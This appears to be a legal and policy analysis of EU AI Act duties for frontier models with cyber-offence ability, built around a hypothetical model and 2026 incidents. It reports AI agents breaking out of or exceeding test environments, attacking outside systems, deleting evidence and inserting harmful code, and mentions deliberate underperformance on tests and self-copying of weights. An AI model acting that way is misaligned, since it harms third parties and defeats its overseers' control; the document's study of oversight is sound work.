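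The company must next identify Kestrel's systemic risks. It has some discretion, but it must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. It therefore cannot skip the cyber assessment because the danger seems remote. The Code describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute to this risk by making such attacks possible for less skilled people, or by making skilled attackers' operations more damaging. If Kestrel attacked a system that nobody had told it to attack, that would also be relevant to the risk of loss of control.

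For each risk, the company then writes scenarios of how it could cause harm. In one, a criminal gang with modest skills might use Kestrel to break into regional hospitals. In another, a well-funded group might use it to find zero-days in the control software of a power grid. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so this is the first step that depends heavily on the company's judgement, and the scenarios it chooses affect the tests that follow.

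### Testing what the model can do

The company must run state-of-the-art evaluations, some of them open-ended, in case Kestrel has abilities that nobody thought to test for. It also gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks. It then works out how each scenario might unfold and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

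The chapter emphasises elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers should adjust the computing budget, the tools and the supporting software, and fine-tune the model where that helps. They must draw out at least as much capability as the attackers in the scenarios could. A company whose scenarios include only amateur attackers could therefore try to justify a weaker test. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test.

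Suppose the company treats Kestrel as dangerous if it completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in at least half of its attempts. Kestrel succeeds in 4 of 10. If its true success rate were 60%, it would still score 4 or lower about one time in six, so ten attempts are too few for a confident answer. Kestrel might also succeed at least half the time if it had a larger token budget.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The flaws may have been in Kestrel's training data, or the simulated network may lack defenders, as AISI's ranges do. Under the Code, tests should be good proxies for behaviour outside the test environment, and it suggests that companies document how that environment differs from the real world. The company needs to know the probability of harm to real hospitals, but the Code gives no formula for deriving it from success on an undefended network.

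The testing team must include people with relevant cyber expertise. It should have enough time and computing power, and access to the version of Kestrel with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. That is enough time to run existing cyber ranges, but not to build a new one as hard as AISI's Zero Energy, which took five months to build.

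The team must also test any safeguards the company relies on. For example, if the company justifies releasing Kestrel on the grounds that it refuses to write exploits, the team must try to break those refusals, including by fine-tuning the model.

### When an outside evaluator must test the model

For a model like Kestrel, the chapter requires testing by independent external evaluators in addition to internal testing. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and sound information security. They must not depend on the provider financially or for their operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. A security firm that the provider pays for one test can presumably qualify, but a firm that earns most of its income from that provider might not.

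A provider may do without an external evaluator only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the provider cannot find anyone qualified despite starting its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. In the latter case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk process, with its report in the AI Office's hands. The provider must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies for the exception if it meets all of these conditions:

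- it raises no materially different risk scenario;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the risk in question, apart from negligible or immaterial differences;
- the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Kestrel does not qualify on cyber offence because it is clearly better at hacking than the company's older model. A smaller, cheaper Kestrel Mini might qualify later, with Kestrel as its reference. If the AI Office or the company then discovered that Kestrel's risks were not acceptable, Kestrel could no longer serve as a reference, and the company would have six months to find another one or complete the steps it had skipped for Mini.

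The exception seems sensible because it saves companies from repeating expensive tests on minor variants. Older models qualify as references without a full assessment, but this is unlikely to exempt a model with strong hacking abilities, because no model completed AISI's simulated corporate attack until Mythos Preview in 2026. The larger weakness is that a mistake in a newer reference model's assessment can carry over to later models, because the AI Office must have received the report but need not have agreed with it.

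External testing also has risks. One of the summer's incidents began with a misconfiguration at Irregular, which was Anthropic's testing partner at the time, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Claude had real internet access in what should have been a simulation, and got into three organisations' systems. Evaluators of a model like Kestrel need secure facilities as well as good tests.

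### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

The company must sort cyber risk into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

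The chapter does not specify where a cyber tier should begin or how wide the margin should be. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, offers a template framework with a sample tier for unacceptable cyber risk, based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this wording and that developers can adapt it.

Suppose that Kestrel can take over an undefended corporate network but has failed against a defended one. Its developer might put it in the second of three tiers and judge the risk acceptable if only vetted security firms have access. A more cautious company could set a lower limit on acceptable risk and keep the same model off the market. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their choices, even though they reached opposite decisions on the same evidence. The Code allows this flexibility for a reason,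 since a fixed limit in a text from July 2025 would probably look odd after Mythos and Astra.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their cyber levels

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated Astra "Critical", remains the foundation, and that the newer document applies parts of it to legal duties in the EU and California. According to Blockport's summary in *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a model in Tier 3 for cyber offence could find zero-days and build working exploits for them. This resembles the first of the two conditions for "Critical". If "Critical" is OpenAI's highest cyber level, Astra is already at the top of the scale, and OpenAI needs a further tier to satisfy the Code.

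Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework under a Californian law that requires such documents. It too sorts models into tiers by capability, and it covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's summary of these risks omits harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess. As a signatory, Anthropic must give the AI Office a framework that covers it, but the Code requires companies to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

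Both companies grade hacking ability in tiers and tie safeguards to those tiers. But each company defines its own tiers, so the same tier number may not mean the same ability. Regulators can compare models better with results from a shared test, such as AISI's cyber ranges, than with the companies' labels.

Blockport reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The AI Act sets no such thresholds and refers instead to a significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. If criminals used Kestrel to shut down 40 hospitals at a cost of €5 million each, and nobody died, the €200 million total would be well below OpenAI's threshold, but the attack could still be a systemic risk under the Act.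 A company may use numerical thresholds to make its assessment workable, but they do not narrow its legal duty.

### Safeguards and protection against theft

Kestrel's safeguards must withstand people who try to get around them, for example with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions) or by fine-tuning the model. Under the chapter, the company chooses which safeguards to use. The chapter's examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access at first to vetted users. A company may also offer tools that help others reduce the risk. For Kestrel, these might help software makers find and repair flaws before attackers do.

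Cyber safeguards have to distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones that can look identical, since a security team and an attacker may both ask for a working exploit. The Code encourages targeted methods that preserve useful abilities, and acknowledges that these take more technical effort. Vetted access suits the problem better than a general refusal because the company can check who the user is. None of these safeguards work once people can download the weights, so an open-weight developer would have to show that the risk is acceptable even after users have removed the refusals.

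The company must also protect Kestrel from theft. It sets a security goal specifying which attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such a group as comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and a strong attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

To meet the goal, the company keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them, runs background checks on staff who could access them, and hires or assigns people to attack its defences. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider and requires isolated environments to stop it from copying itself to outside systems. The summer's incidents suggest that this precaution is needed.

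The minimum does not include state intelligence services. The company must consider other attackers it expects, given Kestrel's abilities, and would find it hard to argue that no government wants a model that finds zero-days, but it makes that judgement itself. The whole commitment also no longer applies if Kestrel is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. That may happen quickly, since Haigh of the UK's NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

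### The model report and monitoring after release

The company must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places Kestrel on the market. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions this reasoning would no longer hold. It includes the evaluation results, any available reports from external evaluators, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The company also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can look for signs that a poor test made Kestrel seem weaker than it is.

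A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version that justifies its decision to release the model. The chapter does not require the AI Office's approval for release. The office therefore might not receive the full report until three weeks after customers start using the model. Whether the duties bind a company before release is a separate legal question.

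The company must update the report if something materially undermines its reasoning, such as further training, new tools or a larger computing budget per task. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This rule would cover a case like Mythos Preview, whose stronger new version kept the old name. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

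After release, the company has to monitor how people use Kestrel. Methods can include searching known malware and public forums for signs of the model, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and paying people who report flaws. In July 2026, the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets with the companies that signed, that they can analyse actual use as part of this monitoring and use the results in the risk assessment, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026).

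Unless Kestrel counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot punish evaluators who follow the Code's rules of conduct, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Researchers who find a way around Kestrel's safeguards would have some protection, but the company sets the criteria for who gets access.

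### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 requires companies to report without undue delay. The chapter sets fixed deadlines for this, counted from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. They apply if the model contributed directly or indirectly to the harm, or if the company has reasonable grounds to suspect that it did.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
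| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved, and what the company is doing or recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. Submitting a report does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

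Suppose criminals use Kestrel to break into a hospital, and the hospital restores its systems after a week. The two-day deadline would probably not apply, because the disruption was reversible, but the five-day deadline for cyberattacks would. If a patient died, the company would still have to report the breach within five days, even though the deadline for reporting a death is ten days.

A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, has no deadline of its own, although the company can be required to update its model report after one. The larger gap is that developers may not know about an attack. A company that runs Kestrel on its own servers may notice an attack in its logs, while the developer of an open-weight model may only learn of one from the news.

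### Self-declaration and the AI Office's checks

Under this system, the provider writes the scenarios, designs most of the tests, defines the risk tiers, chooses the external evaluator and decides whether its own model is acceptable, all while under commercial pressure to release it. A critic could fairly call this self-declaration with extensive documentation. The Code also frequently uses the word "appropriate", which gives a provider room to defend a convenient choice.

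Providers write their own assessments, but they must give their reasons to the AI Office, which can check them. The Office receives the framework and the model report, can ask for more samples from the tests, and has powers to investigate and seek fines. An obviously weak test would be evident from the documents the provider submits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond industry practice at the time, so even a self-written assessment under the Code should contain more than companies would otherwise have produced.

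There is some evidence that the checks happen in practice. Bloomberg reports that in October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to KultureGeek, the Commission sent each company two requests, also asked how they had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and received their replies on 24 November. These questions concern the companies' judgement as well as their paperwork, but the Commission asked them months after the models had broken into real systems.

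The AI Office has also begun to limit how companies set their acceptance criteria. Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, under which a company considers how much danger its model adds beyond that of models already available. A developer could use such a clause to argue that releasing Kestrel changes little because a rival's model hacks equally well. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office said at the July 2026 meeting that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure. Companies still choose their own cyber tiers. To challenge a tier set too high, the AI Office would need to show that the company's justification fails, which would require people who understand cyberattacks as well as the company's testers do.

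## Whether the rules cover testing before release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks from developing them, but Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market from the Act. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers disagree about which provision governs such cases. No court has ruled on this. The text favours the companies if the model had never been released. However, at least one of the models involved seems to have been on sale already, and the exclusion does not cover tests of a released model.

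### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

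On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. It named Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A configuration error at the testing partner, Irregular, had given the models real internet access, so they did not have to break out. According to KultureGeek, they used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. A sceptic quoted by Fortune (2026) said the Anthropic agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The difference between the two companies' incidents may matter legally, because the Commission's public statements refer to a loss of control.

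In tests by the UK's AISI, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos created fake profiles, attacked service providers and deleted the evidence, Fortune reports. AISI considered one agent's attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project the most serious case. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, told the Scientific Panel about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators too, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The targets included European, Australian and American websites.

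### The argument that testing falls outside the Act

The argument for the companies has four steps:

1. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model "prior to [its] being placed on the market or put into service", in the words of Article 2(8).
2. The incidents happened during tests of models that were not yet on the EU market.
3. Escaping from a test does not place a model on the market, because nobody supplies it to anyone in the course of business. It does not put an AI system into service either, because that means supplying the system for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose.
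4. The Act therefore did not apply to the tests, and the companies cannot have breached it by running them badly.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, defends this view in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his remarks that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. He also thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests.

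The definitions support him. *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A model still in the laboratory may therefore not legally be a general-purpose model, however capable it is. The Act also defines a model's provider as a company that places it on the market.

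In April 2025, before the incidents, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) listed the Act's relevance during development and the limits of the research exemption among the uncertainties facing companies.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident during a test is hard to fit into that definition, even if it attacks live servers.

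The second step is the weakest, because it is a claim about particular models on particular days. It seems to be wrong for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The argument that Article 55 covers development

The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which mentions a model's development alongside its placing on the market and its use when it sets out the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the Act never applied during development, the legislators would have had little reason to mention development separately.

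Recital 114 supports the same reading. Under it, providers should evaluate their models, in particular before first placing them on the market, and take appropriate measures throughout a model's lifecycle. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission considers this lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. On that view, the lifecycle of Kestrel, the imagined model from the previous section, had already begun months before the model went on sale.

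Two other provisions support the Commission's position. The duty to notify it of a systemic-risk model can arise before training starts, so at least one duty applies before release. Recital 97 states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do.

Each of these points has a counterargument. Neither a recital nor the Commission's guidelines can override an article. The word "development" in Article 55 would still have some meaning under the companies' reading, because developers keep training models after release. A duty to notify the Commission is much narrower than a duty to run tests safely. The Code of Practice asks for isolated test environments and for a risk framework before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law it is based on.

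A middle reading fits the texts better than either side's. It requires a company to have dealt with the risks from development by the time it releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, comes close to this position in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. He says the Act requires developers "to have addressed" safety risks when a model reaches the market, and notes that the recent incidents happened during testing. This reading gives effect to Article 55 and Recital 114 without making the exclusion meaningless. However, the duty applies only at release. If a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test and the company then decides not to sell it, the company has not breached the AI Act.

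### What the Commission and members of Parliament say

The Commission has described its position in at least three ways. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An anonymous official told Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

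Regnier and the anonymous official both make enforcement depend on an effect in the EU, although they seem to disagree. According to Bloomberg's sources, the breach of the rules is the poor risk assessment, and the escape is evidence of it. On that theory, the Commission could act even if Kestrel had unmonitored internet access for a month and attacked nobody. It could not act in that case if enforcement required an effect in the EU.

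The escape theory has less support in the text, though it is easy to explain to the public. No provision imposes new duties because of harm in the EU market. The nearest is Article 2(1)(c), which extends the Act to AI systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it. But that rule covers systems, while Article 55 covers models, and calling a break-in a "use" of output would stretch the meaning of the word. Article 55 gives the risk-assessment theory a firmer basis, but the exclusion is a direct obstacle if the model was unreleased.

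Four members of the European Parliament told the Commission that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected", AFP reports. They connect this with the Commission's decision to shelve separate rules on liability for AI. The Commission rejects the claim. One of the four, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, also thinks the Act correctly anticipated agents going out of control. This is consistent with his complaint, because a law can identify a danger and still start to apply too late.

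Other laws apply to a break-in whether or not the model was on sale, so "unprotected" is too strong. Pandit mentions EU rules on cybersecurity and data protection. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But criminal law on hacking is a poor substitute for safety duties. The offences in the EU's directive on attacks against information systems require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent if nobody at the company wanted the attack.

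Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, writes that American lawmakers, like those in Europe, face the question of how to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe.

### A released model in an internal test

Suppose a company already sells a model in the EU. Its staff switch off the safeguards and run a new hacking test, and the model gets into a Belgian hospital's network. Both sides of the dispute should be able to agree that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply here, because it covers activity before a model is placed on the market. The company must assess and mitigate the risk, and report any serious incident the model contributed to.

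The Commission's guidelines treat everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, before or after release, as one model. A version tested without safeguards is therefore still the released model, even though the company might object that it was not the version on sale.

Much of the OpenAI case could depend on whether the models involved were already on the EU market. Faegre Drinker distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from a more powerful "unreleased" model, which implies that Sol was already available. If Sol was available in the EU, the Commission can examine how OpenAI assessed and contained it without settling whether the Act covers testing before release. OpenAI could argue that the unreleased model was mainly responsible for the damage, but it might struggle to separate the two models' contributions because about 700 agents took part. For Anthropic, the answer depends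 on whether each model was on the EU market on the day it was tested.

The guidelines may extend the rules to some unreleased models. If OpenAI built the second model by further training on the same pre-training run as Sol, the Commission could treat it as part of a model already on the market. If the second model came from a new run, it is a separate model, and the exclusion is a much stronger defence. Companies seldom publish these details, so the AI Office would need to ask OpenAI for them.

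### An unreleased model in the laboratory

Suppose that Kestrel has just finished training and nobody outside the company has used it. During a test, it breaks into the hospital. On the companies' reading, Article 55 did not apply. On the broad reading, the company breached it by starting the test without adequate containment. On the middle reading, there is no breach yet, but the company cannot lawfully release Kestrel until it has dealt with whatever the escape revealed.

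The companies have the stronger argument here, because Article 2(8) mentions testing explicitly and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a matching exception. The Commission would need the Court of Justice to give more weight to one word in Article 55 and a recital than to two express exclusions. The Court does interpret laws in light of their purpose, and it would be strange for a law about large-scale risks not to cover a model that is causing one. But a company facing a fine could fairly say it had relied on the plain text.

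The result is unsatisfactory for cyber risk in particular. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can hardly harm the public until the public can use it, but a model that attacks networks can do harm as soon as it has tools and an internet connection, and its developer gives it tools to test it. Testers also tend to switch off safeguards when they measure hacking ability, as AISI did in its Zero Energy runs.

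### An unreleased model in daily use

In the third case, a company uses Kestrel only internally for eight months. Its engineers use the model to write software, look for flaws in the company's own systems and check the code of a chat service that customers in the EU pay for. This is not testing in any ordinary sense, so Article 2(8) gives the company less protection.

But the Commission also needs a positive reason for the Act to apply, and the duties for models depend on a model being placed on the market. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that a case can be made under Article 2(1) that the Act applies once a company releases an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use the output of an internal system. For example, a system running in California could fall under the Act if the company passed its output to staff in Dublin.

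The argument is stronger for systems than for models. The Act refers to putting a system into service for one's own use in the EU, but it has no equivalent for models. Kestrel and the software around it could therefore count as a system under the Act even if the duties in Article 55, which concern the model, did not apply.

Recital 97 narrows this gap. It exempts a company's own model from the model duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exemption would make little sense if internal use never triggered duties. Kestrel checks the code of a product on sale in the EU, so the company would find it hard to argue that this use is not essential. Under the recital, systemic-risk models should also always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission therefore has a better case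 here than for a model in the laboratory, though the case still rests largely on a recital.

Article 2(6) also excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service only for scientific research and development. The company could claim that Kestrel's work is all research into better AI. That claim would fail if Kestrel checked the code of a commercial chat service, because research would then not be its only purpose. The claim would be more plausible if the company used Kestrel only to design its next model, even if Kestrel had extensive access to the company's computers.

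Companies have a reason to organise their work around these boundaries. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion of the Act, and one of its three groups of avoision strategies concerns whether an activity falls within the Act's scope. Under the companies' reading of Article 2, a developer that keeps its best model in-house for a year also puts off the strictest duties for a year. Some developers will delay a release because they are worried about the model, and under that reading they would have the fewest legal duties when they had the most reason to be careful.

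### Conduct before August 2026

Even if Article 55 applied to the tests, their timing complicates enforcement by the Commission. The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but as Tech Policy Press explains, the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face took place about three weeks before the later date, and the Anthropic tests began in April.

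The duties already applied to the companies at the time, but the companies could still contest a fine. The legislators postponed Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, to 2 August 2026, and EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one in force when the offence took place. The companies would argue that no fine was in force in July. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Two EU countries probe AI Act’s bans, but legal challenges loom*, reported that the Act's bans on certain AI practices also applied before the penalties did, and that fines imposed too early could have led to legal challenges. That case is only partly comparable, because here the Commission would impose the fine after gaining the power to do so, and the dispute would be about whether the fine could cover earlier conduct.

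The Commission can avoid much of this difficulty by looking at what the companies did after 2 August. If a company still had weak containment on that date, or had not revised its risk assessment in light of the incidents, the breach continued into the period when the Commission could punish it. Any later escape would also fall within that period. The Commission could also order corrective measures, which are not penalties for past conduct. In the autumn it asked the companies how they had changed their practices since the incidents, and the answers would be useful in such a case.

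### Harm inside the EU

The Commission also wants to know which incidents affected Europe. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reports that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. According to Uuk, an open letter from civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers refers to attacks on European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. Published accounts do not place Anthropic's three organisations in Europe.

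How much this matters depends on the Commission's legal theory. If the Act becomes enforceable when an escape affects the EU market, the Commission must prove that effect, and it might have no case against Anthropic if all three organisations were outside the EU. If the breach is a failure to assess risk, the Commission does not have to prove harm. Article 55 refers to possible systemic risks at EU level, and a model that attacks an American company by mistake could as easily have attacked a German one. Harm in Europe would still be useful evidence and could justify a larger fine.

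Regnier's reference to a loss of control is harder to apply to Anthropic than to OpenAI. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic could say that its models stayed within the access they had and that Irregular made the error. That defence fails under the risk-assessment theory, because a provider that gives a capable model to an outside tester should consider what happens if the tester makes a mistake.

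### The Commission's inquiry to date

The sources disagree on some dates, but the main steps are clear enough:

- In late July, both companies briefed the Commission before going public, as officials said in Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally.
- On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to the wider industry, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
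- On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She did not name the recipients, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes, but Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic.
- On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents, according to remarks by Virkkunen in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.
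- On 24 November, the Commission received their replies, KultureGeek reports.
- On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision could slip to January.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the August requests to the 29th, which is probably wrong because Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

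It is harder to tell when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves, but November seems more likely than October, almost four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Euronews and Bloomberg suggest October, and Euronews adds that the AI Office sent its requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. But the topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those Mondaq attributes to the August requests, so she may have been describing letters that were already two months old. Later, in Lisbon, she distinguished those general requests from the specific questions of 6 November, which would also explain why KultureGeek counts two requests to each company.

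According to an account summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked about the incidents, the companies' response to them, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company that cannot follow what its model does in a test will struggle to contain the model, whatever the law requires.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as she believes the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that these two companies and others did not always know what their agents were doing. The Scientific Panel had told her in October that many incidents may go unreported. If the companies' reading of the Act is right, the AI Office cannot require reports on tests of unreleased models.

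By early December, the Commission had not opened proceedings. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would force the Commission to choose a legal theory, though it would not be a finding against either company. A challenge to the Commission's decision could finally give the Court of Justice a chance to rule on Article 2(8).

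### What an amendment would have to say

Parliament and the Council could settle the question by expressly extending the Act to testing. The amendment would have to change three provisions, or state that certain duties apply to systemic-risk models despite them. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research or prototyping, and the definition of a provider leaves out a company that has released nothing.

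It would then need a starting point. One candidate is the start of the large pre-training run, which the Commission already treats as the start of a model's lifecycle, but a half-trained model that can't yet write a working program poses little cyber risk. A better point might be when the developer first gives the model tools that could affect outside systems, or first uses it for ordinary work. The notification duty could support either starting point, because the AI Office should already know by then that the model exists.

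Not every duty makes sense this early. Documentation for business customers can wait until there are customers. The duties that bear on cyber risk are narrower:

- assessing the risk of an escape before a test begins;
- keeping the test environment isolated and monitoring what the model does there;
- being able to stop the model;
- reporting serious incidents, and probably near misses, within fixed deadlines.

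The text would also have to divide responsibility between the developer and an outside evaluator. In the Anthropic case, the evaluator made the configuration error, and in AISI's case the evaluator was a foreign government body. If the developer is liable for every mistake an evaluator makes, it may share its models with fewer evaluators, and the Code depends on outside evaluation. A reasonable rule would require the developer to check the evaluator's containment and the evaluator to report incidents promptly.

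Internal use needs its own clear rule, because its treatment now depends so heavily on a recital. Legislators could treat a systemic-risk model as placed on the market once the developer has used it in its own business for a set period, such as 30 days. They would have to decide whether this covers use outside the EU. The EU has obvious leverage over a company that sells other models in Europe, but little over a laboratory with no European business, even if that laboratory's model attacks European networks.

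*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models or code with their papers can already fall under the Act, although legislators did not intend to interfere with science. Removing the exclusion for everyone would make this problem worse. Limiting the change to systemic-risk models would spare nearly all universities, because few can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

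An amendment would not apply to the events of July, and OpenAI and Anthropic could cite the proposal as evidence that existing law does not cover testing. The Commission could reduce that risk by presenting the amendment as a clarification or by revising its guidelines first. Revising the guidelines is quicker, but they bind neither the companies nor the courts. Waiting for a judgment would eliminate the risk, but a case that has not yet begun could take years to decide, and developers will test many stronger models in the meantime.

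## Who supervises frontier models, with what powers and staff

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act against frontier model developers. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model and require changes. It can also take a model off the EU market and fine the provider. From 2 August to early December 2026, it publicly used only the power to demand information. Around 40 of the AI Office's staff work on AI safety, which is few for the number of companies and risks they must cover.

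### The AI Office and its advisers

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By contrast, national authorities enforce EU data protection law and cooperate on cross-border cases. Because supervision of models is centralised, a developer gains nothing by basing itself in a country with a lenient regulator, but no other authority can step in if the Commission's AI Office is slow. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but they have no such powers themselves.

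Several bodies advise the AI Office, but none can give orders to developers. The Commission must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, before it evaluates a model. Frontier models take up only part of the Board's time. Uuk reports that at the Board's meeting on 18 November, the Commission reviewed recent technical developments, while the member states compared their experience with AI literacy, market surveillance and prohibited practices. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the Council presidency. From the next meeting, expected in March, the Board's rules will provide for a chair elected for two years.

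The Scientific Panel has more influence over individual cases, because its qualified alerts can lead the Commission to investigate or designate a model. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems.

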